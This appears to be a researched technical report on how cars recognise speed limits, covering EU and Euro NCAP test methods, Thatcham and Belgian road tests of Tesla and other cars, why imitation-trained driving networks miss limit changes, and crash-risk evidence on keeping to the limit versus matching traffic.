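The road test behind the EU's 90 per cent requirement is 400 kilometres long, though it may stop after 300 if the score has settled. Towns, country roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the distance, and at least 15 per cent must be in the dark. The manufacturer agrees the route with the testers and the approval authority. If the system learns from experience, the manufacturer may drive the car beforehand to prepare it, but not on the test route, because the system could memorise the signs.

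The score leaves out many of the hardest places. Testers exclude stretches where signs are missing, twisted, partly hidden or so badly placed that a driver new to the road would be unsure whether they applied. They also exclude stretches where signs have confusing details about time, weather, vehicle type or neighbouring lanes. If the car got such a stretch right, the manufacturer can ask the testers to count it. A score of 90 per cent therefore describes performance on roads with fairly clear signs, and a car can still earn it with the wrong limit for up to 40 kilometres.

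Measuring by distance also hides mistakes where the limit changes. On 100 kilometres of country road, the limit might be 90 but drop to 70 for 800 metres at each of ten junctions. A car that showed 90 throughout would be right for 92 kilometres. It would meet the 80 per cent standard for a single type of road despite being wrong at every junction.

### How cars did on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British centre that assesses cars for insurers, measured this gap in a road test published in June 2026. Its staff spent more than three weeks driving three cars a total of just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. They scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and also by whether it showed the correct limit each time the limit changed. The results below come from Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

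| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit | Size of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | Much larger than the Tesla's |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | Usually 10 mph, too high or too low |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | No figure given |

All three cars scored above the EU's 90 per cent threshold, which is measured by distance, but the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of speed limit and the BMW at one in ten. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, suggested a minimum of 90 per cent at changes of limit. The BMW would have narrowly passed, and the other two would have failed.

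Comparing the two scores gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG had the wrong limit at 25.7 per cent of changes but over 8.7 per cent of the distance. If each wrong stretch began at a change, it was on average about a third as long as the usual distance between changes. The fraction is about a sixth for the BMW and about an eighth for the Tesla. Either the cars soon switched to the right limit, or the errors fell mostly on short stretches. The second would be more worrying, because a short stretch with its own limit is often a village or a dangerous junction.

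Combining a map with a camera was not enough to ensure that a car showed the right speed limit. The MG ZS came last, even though its hybrid version, according to Euro NCAP, combines map limits with live camera readings of fixed, variable and temporary signs. The Tesla did worse in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and it had trouble with LED signs. The EU's catalogue requires electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras can capture them, though signs on some roads may refresh more slowly. The Tesla's result covers only the limit it displayed, not how fast its supervised driving system would have gone.

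*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars also showed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. These were probably camera errors, since a map company would have little reason to store a limit of 100 mph on a British road. If so, the cars displayed an impossible camera reading instead of a plausible limit from the map. Thatcham warned that such a reading could make a car brake or accelerate harshly if its cruise control follows the limit.

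A test of three cars in one country can't show how accurate cars are in general, and Thatcham has an interest in the subject because it will use such tests in a new rating for insurers. Its point about method is stronger than its ranking of the cars, because the gap between the two scores appeared in every car and follows from the arithmetic of distance.

Euro NCAP has adopted both measures for 2026. Its testers drive at least 2,000 kilometres through three to five countries, and a car earns two points for getting the limit right over more than 80 per cent of the distance. Another two points depend on the share of events, such as a change of limit, that it identifies correctly. A draft from November 2024 set the threshold for events at 80 per cent too (Euro NCAP, 2024), but the final rules add an allowance of 10 percentage points. With Thatcham's scores, the MG would have missed the draft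 threshold but met the final one. The event score covers only the kinds of limit that the manufacturer claims the car can recognise.

At least 60 per cent of the Euro NCAP route is on motorways and other major roads, and at most 10 per cent is in towns. That suits a test of cruise control, but limits on major roads change less often, which makes the distance score easy to achieve. Small samples also limit what any of these tests can prove. A car that gets 90 out of 100 limit changes right could have a true rate between about 83 and 95 per cent. Euro NCAP (2025) states in its protocol for trucks that its road test is not meant to give statistically significant evidence for the whole of Europe. Van der Laan and colleagues add that, without an agreed method for judging maps, results may vary between assessors.

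### What a wrong limit does to a strict cap

A strict cap can only use the believed limit. On a journey with 30 changes of limit, a car as accurate as Thatcham's BMW would therefore apply the wrong cap about three times, and one as accurate as the MG about eight times. The car speeds while staying within its cap if the believed limit is too high, and holds up traffic or brakes without warning if it is too low.

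These two errors call for different remedies, so it matters which is more common. Neither Auto Express nor Awan gives the proportions. The errors that Johanna.be found around Brussels tended to lead to speeding. Supporters of a strict cap therefore need to let the driver correct the car in both directions. ETSC already accepts that the driver can use the accelerator to override a limit that is too low. When the limit is too high, the driver needs an easy way to set a lower speed.

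The case for letting the driver decide is strongest for large errors, because drivers tend to notice them. A 10 mph error like the Tesla's usually does less harm, but the driver is also less likely to catch it.

Contextual speed, which Traficom describes as a setting for doubtful limits, offers a third source of evidence when the map and the camera together leave an even chance that the limit is 50 or 80 km/h, as in the earlier example near motorway exits. Suppose the surrounding cars are doing 80. If traffic moves at that speed on 90 per cent of roads with a limit of 80 but on only 10 per cent of roads with a limit of 50, the chance that the limit is 50 drops to 10 per cent, and following the traffic is sensible. But if drivers commonly ignore the lower limit, and do 80 on half of the roads where it applies, the chance that the limit is 50 is still 36 per cent. A car that followed the traffic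 would then exceed the limit by 30 km/h in more than a third of such cases, on the roads where speeding is already most common.

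## Why a learned system may miss a limit change or a driver's adjustment

A car can display the right limit and still drive at the wrong speed, because its speed also depends on the driving policy and the driver's setting. Tesla recalled cars for such faults in February 2023 (recall 23V-085). NHTSA wrote that the software, then called FSD Beta, might "respond insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits" and might "not adequately account for the driver's adjustment" when the driver had chosen to exceed the limit. *Tesla Will Recall Over 360,000 Cars With FSD Beta* (Dnistran, 2023) quotes both phrases from the agency's notice.

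### What the recall established

NHTSA found the faults in its own tests, during a wider investigation of Tesla's driving software. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, that the agency had concluded FSD Beta created an unreasonable risk through "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". NHTSA asked Tesla for a recall on 25 January 2023. After several meetings Tesla agreed on 7 February, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Besides the speed-limit fault, the recall covered faults involving yellow lights, stop signs and turn-only lanes. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might relate to any of the four faults, and knew of no injuries or deaths.

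Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update. In its filing with NHTSA, Tesla wrote only that the update would improve how FSD Beta "negotiates certain driving maneuvers". Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, lists version 2022.45.10 and later as repaired and doesn't mention speed limits. In the filing, the "Description of the Cause" is given as NR, for "not reported". The public record therefore doesn't show what went wrong with the cars' speed or what Tesla changed.

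Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that he doubted an update could fix everything, because Tesla relied on cameras and "cameras can miss a lot of things". That would explain why a car never detected a new limit, but not why it mishandled the driver's adjustment.

### Two readings of the second fault

Tesla described the speed fault differently from NHTSA. It wrote in its filing that the fault occurs in "certain variable speed zones", where the car adjusts its speed according to the signs it has detected, the driver's speed offset, or both. Tesla doesn't mention the accelerator, which NHTSA's broader phrase, "the driver's adjustment", could also cover.

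On one reading, the driver asked for 60 km/h in a 50 zone and the car stayed at 50. On the other, the car kept the driver's adjustment for too long. He chose a margin of 20 km/h above the limit on a road with a limit of 100, and the car still applied it in the next village, driving at 70 where the limit was 50.

The wording "not adequately account for" fits the first reading better, but the rest of the record favours the second. NHTSA objected to software that "allows a vehicle to exceed speed limits", and a car that fails to speed up doesn't exceed any limit. Tesla's mention of the offset also supports the second reading, as does Krisher's paraphrase of the fault as "it seems to go too fast".

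If the second reading is right, the software may have worked as programmed, and the mistake was in the rule that adds the same margin to every limit.

At the time of the recall, Tesla's software still used written rules for much of the driving. Tesla moved towards an end-to-end design later, with version 12. The earlier software already used neural networks to interpret camera images, so some of the faults may have started in those networks. But the recall can't show how an end-to-end system fails, because it describes two symptoms that such a system could produce in quite different ways.

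### Copying drivers who exceed the limit

Most end-to-end systems learn by imitation. The network receives recorded camera images and predicts what the human driver did next, and the training software adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the prediction and the recording. This procedure doesn't check whether the driving was legal. If the recorded drivers usually drive at 57 where the limit is 50, a network that copies them perfectly will also drive at 57, and its training error will be zero.

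*Control-ITRA* (2025), a study of a model that drives simulated cars, found that the model "very closely imitates the speed distribution of the dataset". To keep a model from learning to speed, a developer could delete every recording in which the driver was speeding, but that requires knowing the correct limit on every stretch of road. It also skews the remaining data. On roads where most people speed, many drivers who kept to the limit were stuck behind another car, so the network would see few examples of a car holding the limit on an empty road.

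Drivers also disagree with one another. If half of them pass a sign at 50 and half at 60, and training penalises the square of the error, the best single prediction is 55, a speed that none of them chose. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated expert drivers, each run three times through the same emergency-braking scene. The two braked at markedly different points on the road. The expert that followed written rules drove identically every time, while the speed of the one that had learned by trial and error varied by about 3 m/s (11 km/h) from run to run.

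The researchers, from BMW and universities in Munich and Vienna, also conclude that a network trained to copy recorded driving cannot adjust its speed to a driver's preference. Each recording contains only one speed for its scene, so the network never learns that a slower or faster speed would also have been acceptable.

### Current speed as a shortcut

A car's speed half a second from now is nearly always close to its speed now. A network that receives the current speed as input can therefore match most recordings without using speed limit signs.

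*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this kind of shortcut in a driving network. The network's input images included a dashboard light that came on whenever the driver braked, and the network learned to brake when the light was on. This matched the recordings very well but was useless on the road, where the light came on only after the car had braked. Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault the same year in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car would stop at a red light and sometimes never start again, because in the training data a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later. Both studies used small networks by today's standards, and developers have known about the problem since then.

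The shortcut is still a good predictor. *AutoE2E* (2026) compares several driving networks with a baseline that assumes the car keeps its present speed and direction, using 202 moments from recorded drives. The baseline's predicted position was off by an average of 0.4 metres after one second and 3.2 metres after three seconds.

A missed limit change is hard to detect among errors of that size. After three seconds, a driver who is slowing from 60 to 50 km/h over five seconds is only 2.5 metres behind a car that stayed at 60.

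An open-loop test can also hide the fault. It compares the network's predictions with a recording, which supplies the car's speed at every moment. When the human driver slows for a village, the network receives the lower speed a moment later and copies it, so it appears to follow the limit slightly late. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, in a simulator or on a road, and receives only the speed it has produced itself. If it relies on copying its current speed, it enters the village at 80 and does not slow down.

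### How rare limit changes are

Take a road where the limit changes every 2 km and cars travel at 60 km/h. A car meets a new limit every 120 seconds. If drivers need 5 seconds to adjust, the share of training frames that show an adjustment is

5 / 120 = 4.2 per cent

In the other 95.8 per cent, the driver has already settled at a speed that suits the limit, and the network can copy that speed without learning why the driver chose it.

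Ignoring speed limits therefore adds very little to a network's training error. During a five-second drop from 60 to 50 km/h, the speed falls by 2 km/h each second. If the driver changes speed for no other reason, a network that predicts the speed half a second ahead by repeating the current speed is wrong by 1 km/h during those five seconds and exactly right the rest of the time. Its average error over the whole drive is 0.04 km/h. If the same network controlled the car, it would drive 10 km/h over the limit for the next two kilometres.

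The share of frames that train the network to respond to signs is even smaller than 4 per cent. Once the driver has begun to brake, the network can predict more braking from the falling speed in the preceding frames. It needs the sign only to predict the start of the adjustment. If the start lasts half a second, it fills 0.4 per cent of the frames.

A network can still learn to handle limit changes. A company with a million hours of recordings would have about 40,000 hours of adjustments. It can also give those frames more weight, and ten times the normal weight would raise their share of the training from 4 to about 30 per cent. But it has to find them first, which again requires a correct limit for each stretch of road. If nobody corrects for the rarity of limit changes, a network may neglect them, and outsiders can't tell how thoroughly Tesla or any other carmaker makes that correction.

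### A sign that is no longer in view

A speed limit applies long after the car has passed the sign. Some production cars store recognised signs in a separate memory, but a network that works directly from images has only the frames it receives, which may cover just a few seconds.

Training data can have the same gap. Bench2Drive, a widely used simulated test for end-to-end systems, comes with 10,000 training clips of about 150 metres each, or 11 seconds at 50 km/h, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). If there were a speed limit sign every 2 km, about one clip in 13 would contain one. In the other 12, the network has to reproduce the driver's speed without seeing the sign the driver was following.

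A learned system can still do fairly well by using clues that usually go with a low speed, such as narrow lanes, parked cars, houses close to the road and the car's own speed. These clues work when a street's appearance matches its limit, but they fail where a city has cut the limit from 50 to 30 on a wide, straight street without changing the street itself. Drivers also go too fast on such streets, which is one reason the recordings contain this mistake.

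### The driver's setting as an input

A driver who chooses a set speed or an offset expects the system to use it. But recordings of people driving by hand contain no such setting. If engineers add an input for the setting after training, the network will not have learned how to respond to it.

Developers can add a requested speed to a recorded drive afterwards. Software works out how fast the driver went and gives the network that speed as though the driver had requested it beforehand. The network then learns to associate requests with speeds. But the training data contains only requests that suited the scene, because each comes from a driver who was actually there. It has no examples of a request for 40 on a clear road where everyone does 80, which a driver might want in freezing rain.

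A company could instead record drives with cruise control on, where real settings exist. Then the network may learn to discount them. A simple model illustrates this, in which the system predicts its next speed as a weighted sum:

next speed = a × current speed + b × set speed

On a clear road with the car already at its set speed of 100, the current speed and the set speed are both 100, so any weights a (on the current speed) and b (on the set speed) that add up to 1 give the right answer. Behind a lorry doing 80, the current speed and the next speed are both 80 while the set speed is still 100. The only weights that fit both cases are a = 1 and b = 0. The set speed affects the next speed only while the car is speeding up or slowing down towards it. If the car pulls out from behind the lorry and reaches 82 half a second later, b should be 0.1, but the gap between the current speed and the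 set speed closes within seconds. Training on all three cases together therefore pushes b close to zero, and the car responds little when the driver changes the set speed.

A real network can learn to use the setting when the road is clear and ignore it behind a lorry, because it isn't tied to one fixed pair of weights. To learn this, it needs enough clear-road examples in which the setting and the current speed differ. I suspect collecting those examples is most of the work.

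### Experiments on requested speeds

*Control-ITRA* tested a model trained to accept a target speed, using seven targets in five simulated scenes at locations new to the model. The model reached a given speed much more often when it was told to aim for it, especially at low speeds, with hardly any more infractions. At high speeds it met the target less often and collided more. The researchers give three reasons for the missed targets. The single-lane test roads left little room for high speeds, the simulator fixed each car's starting speed, and the training data included few fast drives. The third reason is the gap described above, since the model followed requests best where it had seen many examples.

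Aghajanzadeh and colleagues avoid training on drivers' requests. Their system, CLAP-AD, attaches to an existing end-to-end network and still learns the car's path by imitation. For the speed, it scores each candidate in a list for the risk of a collision, of running a red light and of running a stop sign. The last two risks depend on how hard the car would have to brake, which is v²/2d for a speed v and a stop line at distance d. To stop at a line 40 metres away, a car must brake at 2.4 m/s² from 50 km/h and at 4.7 m/s² from 70 km/h. A written rule then discards the candidates that score badly and picks the remaining speed closest to the driver's request. If none remains, the car brakes.

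CLAP-AD scored 82.5 for Speed-Adherence on Bench2Drive-Speed, a set of 48 simulated routes on which the car receives a requested speed at every moment. Speed-Adherence measures how closely the car's actual speed follows the request. The best existing system, TFv6, scored 12.9 points lower.

Systems without an input for requests still receive a score, which reflects how often their own speed happens to match the requested one. A system can therefore score 70 without responding to requests, so the improvement to 82.5 is larger than it looks. Adding CLAP-AD to TFv6 slightly lowered its general driving score, although it greatly improved two older networks.

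Neither experiment measured whether a car keeps to the posted limit. CLAP-AD has no criterion for obeying the limit, so if a driver requested 80 in a 50 zone and nothing stood in the way, its rule would choose 80. In the original Bench2Drive, the Efficiency measure compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, which gives a developer no reason to make the car drive slower than speeding traffic.

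SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, can process text and reason about a scene in words. But it still learns its speed by copying a demonstration, according to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, who find that this leaves the driver no control over the speed. Such a model could describe a 30 sign correctly and still drive past it at the speed that people in its recordings did.

### Three remedies and what each gives up

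The simplest remedy is to give the network the believed limit as a number, along with the images. The network then still has the limit after the sign is out of view, and it can still slow down for bends and fog. But this doesn't guarantee that the car will keep to the limit. As with the set speed, the network may learn that the number adds little information beyond the current speed, or that drivers habitually exceed it by 10 per cent.

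Developers can also penalise speeding during training. Let v_d be the speed of the human driver, L the limit and λ the weight of the penalty. For a speed v above the limit, the network then minimises

(v − v_d)² + λ(v − L)²

The loss is lowest at v = (v_d + λL) / (1 + λ), where v_d is the drivers' speed, L is the limit and λ is the weight of the penalty. Where drivers do 60 and the limit is 50, a weight of 1 brings the network down to 55, a weight of 4 to 52 and a weight of 9 to 51, but no weight brings it all the way to 50. A heavier penalty also makes the car drive less like the surrounding traffic, and training fixes the balance, so a driver can't adjust it later. Wrong limits in the training data would teach the network to slow down or speed up in the wrong places.

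Results from related methods are not encouraging either. Some systems score possible manoeuvres on how closely they resemble human driving and on other criteria, such as collisions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found the evidence for these extra criteria "mixed at best" in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. One system improved only marginally with them, and another did best with imitation alone.

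A fixed ceiling outside the network is the only one of the three that can ensure compliance. The network outputs a speed, and a line of ordinary code reduces it to the ceiling if it is higher. Engineers can test that line separately, and a regulator can understand it. The ceiling can also account for a driver's margin or a lower speed that the driver has set.

A speed ceiling set in code gives up some of the coordination that made the end-to-end design attractive. If the network plans to overtake a lorry at 95 but the ceiling holds the car to 80, the car spends longer beside the lorry than planned. When the limit drops, the code also has to lower the ceiling gradually, because an instant cut from 80 to 50 would mean hard braking. If the system has the wrong limit, the ceiling will be wrong too.

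CLAP-AD suggests a compromise. Its list of candidate speeds exists outside the network, so an engineer could remove those above the limit before the rule chooses one, and the system would still check the rest for safety. But the method discards what human drivers know about speed. Its three criteria don't cover a wet bend or a narrow street with children on the pavement, where a network that copies human drivers might well slow down.

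For the failures in this section, I think the best starting point is a speed ceiling written in code, combined with a network trained to accept requests for lower speeds. The limit is easy to code because it is a maximum, but a suitable speed below it isn't easy to code.

### The American investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, of current FSD versions in an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The reports mostly concern cars that drove through red lights or into opposing lanes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) mentions no cases of speeding, though it allows the agency to consider other violations.

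By December NHTSA had 62 complaints from the public. The alleged defect in its letter of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covers responses to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" that may break the law. A missed speed-limit sign would fit that description, but the listed examples are red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. The investigation therefore offers no evidence that current versions miss limit changes. It doesn't rule this out either, because people are more likely to report a car that runs a red light than one that does 40 in a 30 zone.

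In its letter, NHTSA asks for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should record what the system perceived, whether that conflicted with the map, what the system planned, what it displayed to the driver, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated. A similar timeline for a speeding car would show whether the system missed the sign or recognised it and drove too fast anyway.

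### School zones

A University of Queensland (2026) article describes 100 days of driving with FSD on Australian roads. At time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones, testers had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time. On one occasion, the car slowed to the school limit in the evening, when the limit no longer applied.

The testers observed the interventions, but the cause is harder to establish. In the evening case, the car seems to have responded to the number on the sign but not to the hours. In the other cases, it may have failed to read the sign, failed to work out that the limit was in force, or done both correctly and still driven at the road's usual speed. A school zone is a hard test for a system that learns by imitation, because the street looks the same at 8.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night but the proper speed differs.

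In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition's allegation that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones, and had not yet decided whether to investigate it. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### What the car did in Brussels

The most detailed road evidence comes from Belgium, where the road-safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 about 400 km between the afternoon of 20 July and the morning of 22 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels* gives the exact times. The car ran version 14.2.2.6 in the Standard profile, with the speed offset at zero and contextual speed off, so neither a margin set by the driver nor contextual speed can explain what followed.

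Johanna.be's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that the car broke the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 stretches. It gives an average speed of 44 km/h for those 16, but Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* points out that this is the average of the car's highest speeds there, not its usual speed. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, the car exceeded the limit in 5 of 12 cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, though it generally drove carefully and courteously around cyclists and pedestrians.

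The 55 per cent is a rough figure because it comes from one car on 29 chosen stretches. Even if the stretches had been picked at random, the true rate could lie between about 38 and 72 per cent.

The screen showed a wrong, higher limit on about 90 per cent of the stretches. Often it first showed the 30 limit correctly, then switched to 50 a few seconds later although the car had not passed another sign, and the car adjusted its speed to match, according to Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België*. A Citroën C3 with conventional sign recognition displayed the correct 30 throughout on the same routes, so unclear signs can hardly be to blame.

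The switch from 30 to 50 has been observed but not yet explained. At least three causes would produce it, and each implies something that a further test could check.

| Possible cause | Where the display would switch | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The system loses the sign from memory and falls back on the normal town limit | After a similar time or distance on every street | A repeat sign further along |
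| A limit of 50 stored in the map replaces the reading | At the same point on every drive | A corrected map |
| The system decides that the sign belongs to another road | Soon after the sign, mostly near junctions | A repeat sign away from the junction |

The wrong number was typically 50, the ordinary limit in Belgian towns. This suggests a default or a map value rather than a misread digit, but it isn't enough to tell which of the three was the cause.

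The wrong limit on the screen does not fully account for the speeding either. The car displayed too high a limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches (90 per cent) but exceeded 30 on only 16, so on roughly ten it stayed within the legal limit despite displaying a higher one. Slower traffic explains some of these cases, but perhaps not many, because the share of stretches on which the car sped rose only to 59 per cent when no car or red light was in the way. The network may have chosen a lower speed because the street was narrow or busy, as a system that learned from drivers should. If so, the false 50 removed the cap of 30, and the network then chose its speed to suit the street.

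According to The Straits Times, a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, replied that it is "a learning system that continuously processes new and additional information". That may prove right in time, but the November update that cut the speed offset reportedly contains version 14.2.2.6, which Johanna.be had already tested in July. If so, any improvement since July is more likely to have come from new map data or from the code around the network than from further learning.

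Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the test. Earlier in September it had published its own study, concluding that cars using FSD don't speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. Both findings could be true, since many people drive at 44 on a wide street with a limit of 30, and a network trained on their driving would likely do the same.

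## Whether it is safer to keep to the limit or to the traffic

Tesla says, as reassurance, that its cars match the surrounding traffic, and Google's engineers once had the same aim. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving project, said that driving more slowly than speeding traffic could be dangerous. Google's car would therefore exceed the limit by up to 10 mph to keep pace, according to Road Safety GB's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014).

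The project became Waymo, which has since done the opposite. When Waymo opened its driverless taxis to freeway trips in November 2025, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that they would obey the limit except in rare situations and might be much slower than the traffic. The Road to Autonomy's *Waymo's Highway Launch* asks whether a cap of 65 mph is the safest choice when the surrounding cars are doing 70 to 75.

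The disputed claim is that a car keeping to the limit among faster cars creates more danger than it avoids. The slower car makes other drivers brake or overtake, but it also stops sooner and hits less hard. The claim is therefore true only if crashes caused by the difference in speed do more harm than the lower speed prevents, so evidence that some such crashes happen is not enough to prove it.

### How crashes rise with average speed

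The standard way to estimate what a lower speed prevents is the power model of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, which he tested in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). In this model, the number of crashes on a road changes with a power of the average speed:

crashes after = crashes before × (average speed after / average speed before)ⁿ

Nilsson put the exponent n at 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. With an exponent of 4, traffic moving 10 per cent faster would have 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times as many fatal crashes, and traffic moving 50 per cent faster would have 1.5⁴ = 5.06 times as many. Tesla's European offset now goes up to 10 per cent and once went up to 50, but these increases in fatal crashes would apply only if all the traffic on a road sped up by that much.

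Later researchers estimated the exponents from data. ONISR (2019), the French road-safety observatory, lists values that the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik published in 2009. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only studies with at least some data from after 2000.

| Outcome | Nilsson | Elvik 2009, country roads and motorways | Elvik 2009, urban roads | Elvik and colleagues 2019 |
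|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | No estimate |
| People killed | Between 4 and 8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Crashes with injuries | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

A Norwegian case shows how to calculate such an exponent. The authorities lowered the limit from 80 to 70 km/h on 741 km of road. The average speed fell from 75.3 to 71.2 km/h and deaths fell by 29 per cent, so n = ln(0.713) / ln(71.2/75.3) = 6.0. Elvik and colleagues combined 18 such estimates for deaths and 31 for injury crashes. They suggest that better car equipment may have made speed matter more. A car with stability control and brake assistance might just avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, while an older car would crash at both speeds.

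The power model predicts the same effect for a cut from 30 to 20 km/h as for one from 90 to 60, because both are cuts of a third. In 2013 Elvik reported that the effect also depends on the initial speed, and fitted an exponential model instead:

crashes after = crashes before × e^(β × change in average speed in km/h)

The current value of β is 0.08 for deaths and 0.06 for injury crashes. An increase from 30 to 33 km/h therefore multiplies deaths by 1.27, and an increase from 100 to 110 km/h multiplies them by 2.2. Both models fit the data very well, and the Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* now uses the exponential one.

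The evidence is thinnest for fast roads, where people most often argue for matching the traffic. When Elvik and colleagues included roads with average speeds above 95 km/h, their estimates implied that slowing from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. They call that implausible and consider the results from slower roads more robust.

### From the average to one car

Both models use the average speed on a road, not the speeds of individual cars. On a motorway where everyone does 110 km/h, every driver could slow down by 1 km/h, or one driver in ten could slow to 100. Either way, the average falls to 109, and an exponent of 4 gives 3.6 per cent fewer fatal crashes. Supporters of matching the traffic would expect the second case to be more dangerous because the cars travel at different speeds. The models can't be used to test this because they leave out the spread of speeds. *Using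 Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024), a guide for practitioners, stresses that the principles behind a model matter when choosing one.

The best-known evidence on individual speeds is more than 60 years old. Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*, studied 600 miles of American highway in 11 states. He took the estimated speeds of nearly 10,000 drivers from accident records and compared them with speeds in normal traffic. For each speed, he divided the number of drivers in crashes by the distance driven at that speed. The crash rate was highest at very low speeds, lowest near the average and higher again at very high speeds, forming a U-shaped curve.

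Solomon also found that in a third of the pairs of cars in rear-end collisions, the two speeds had differed by 30 mph or more, compared with 1 per cent of pairs in normal traffic. He limited his findings to rural highways that were not freeways. Cirillo extended the curve to interstate freeways in 1968, but counted only crashes between vehicles going the same way, which are the crashes that speed differences affect most.

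### What was wrong with the curve

The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) criticizes this work for relying on estimates of the crashed cars' speeds by the police, the drivers or other people. Random errors in such estimates can produce a U shape even if every speed is equally safe, because they move some ordinary speeds to the ends of the scale, where few people drive.

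The second fault is that many of the slow cars that crashed were probably turning, stopping or joining the road, whereas the researchers had measured normal speeds away from junctions. If turning cars account for 20 of every 100 crashes, but only 1 per cent of the measured driving is at such low speeds, slow driving appears about 25 times as dangerous as other driving, even if none of the slow cars that crashed were cruising.

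Slow human drivers may also be risky for reasons other than their speed. A 1997 study of night-time police stops in the United States found that 48 per cent of drivers going more than 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9 per cent of those at least 10 mph over it. Alcohol does not impair an automated car that keeps to 65 mph among faster traffic.

A Waymo's speed also differs much less from that of the surrounding traffic. Solomon's example was a driver doing 40 or 80 mph where the average was 60. A Waymo doing 65 mph among cars doing 70 to 75 is only 5 to 10 mph slower.

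### Studies with better measurements

The Research Triangle Institute tried to correct both faults on an Indiana highway with limits of 40 to 65 mph. Sensors in the road recorded speeds continuously, and trained investigators examined 114 crashes, 44 per cent of which involved turning vehicles. West and Dunn reported in 1971 that when they excluded those crashes, the risk hardly varied within 15 mph of the average speed. Vehicles travelling much faster or slower than average still had about six times the average risk.

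Australian researchers found a clearer difference between fast and slow drivers. In 1991 Fildes and colleagues measured drivers' speeds unobtrusively and then asked them about past crashes. Faster drivers reported more crashes, but slower drivers did not. In 1997 Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of over 150 cars in injury crashes in 60 km/h zones and compared them with the speeds of passing traffic at the same places and times. The risk was lowest near or below the median speed. Nearly a quarter of the crashed cars were travelling at more than 72 km/h, compared with 2 per cent of the traffic, so cars above that speed were about 16 times as likely to crash as the rest.

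That figure may be too high. Ezra Hauer, a Canadian traffic-safety researcher, objected that the Australian studies of this type did not control for differences between drivers and that their method of calculating relative risk could inflate it. Elvik and colleagues accepted both points and re-analysed three of the studies with a different measure. The risk still rose with a driver's own speed, perhaps slightly less steeply than crashes rise with the average speed of traffic. There is little data on very slow cars. Kloeden's 1997 study had only four cars at its lowest speed, and none of them had crashed.

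In 1990, however, Harkey and colleagues again found a U-shaped curve on roads in Colorado and North Carolina, even after leaving out crashes at junctions. But they relied on police estimates of speed, as the early studies had. The danger of driving faster than the traffic therefore shows up under every method, while the danger of driving slightly slower mostly disappears when researchers measure speeds well.

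### Why a speed difference can still be dangerous

Hauer gave the speed-difference argument its best theoretical basis in 1971. He calculated how often a driver overtakes or is overtaken, and found that this happens least at the median speed. For example, a motorway might have 20 cars per kilometre, two travelling at 100 km/h and 18 at 110. The faster cars approach each slower one at a relative speed of 10 km/h, so 10 × 18 = 180 of them pass it every hour, or one every 20 seconds. If the slower car speeds up to 110, they no longer pass it.

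But most of these encounters are harmless, and the crashes they cause tend to be less severe. When a car runs into the back of a similar one that is 10 mph slower, each changes speed by about 5 mph. In American data on crashes that needed a tow truck, changes of up to 10 mph seriously injured about 1 occupant in 100, compared with 28 in 100 for changes of 31 to 40 mph. A crash at a small speed difference can still be serious if it pushes a car into another lane or a barrier.

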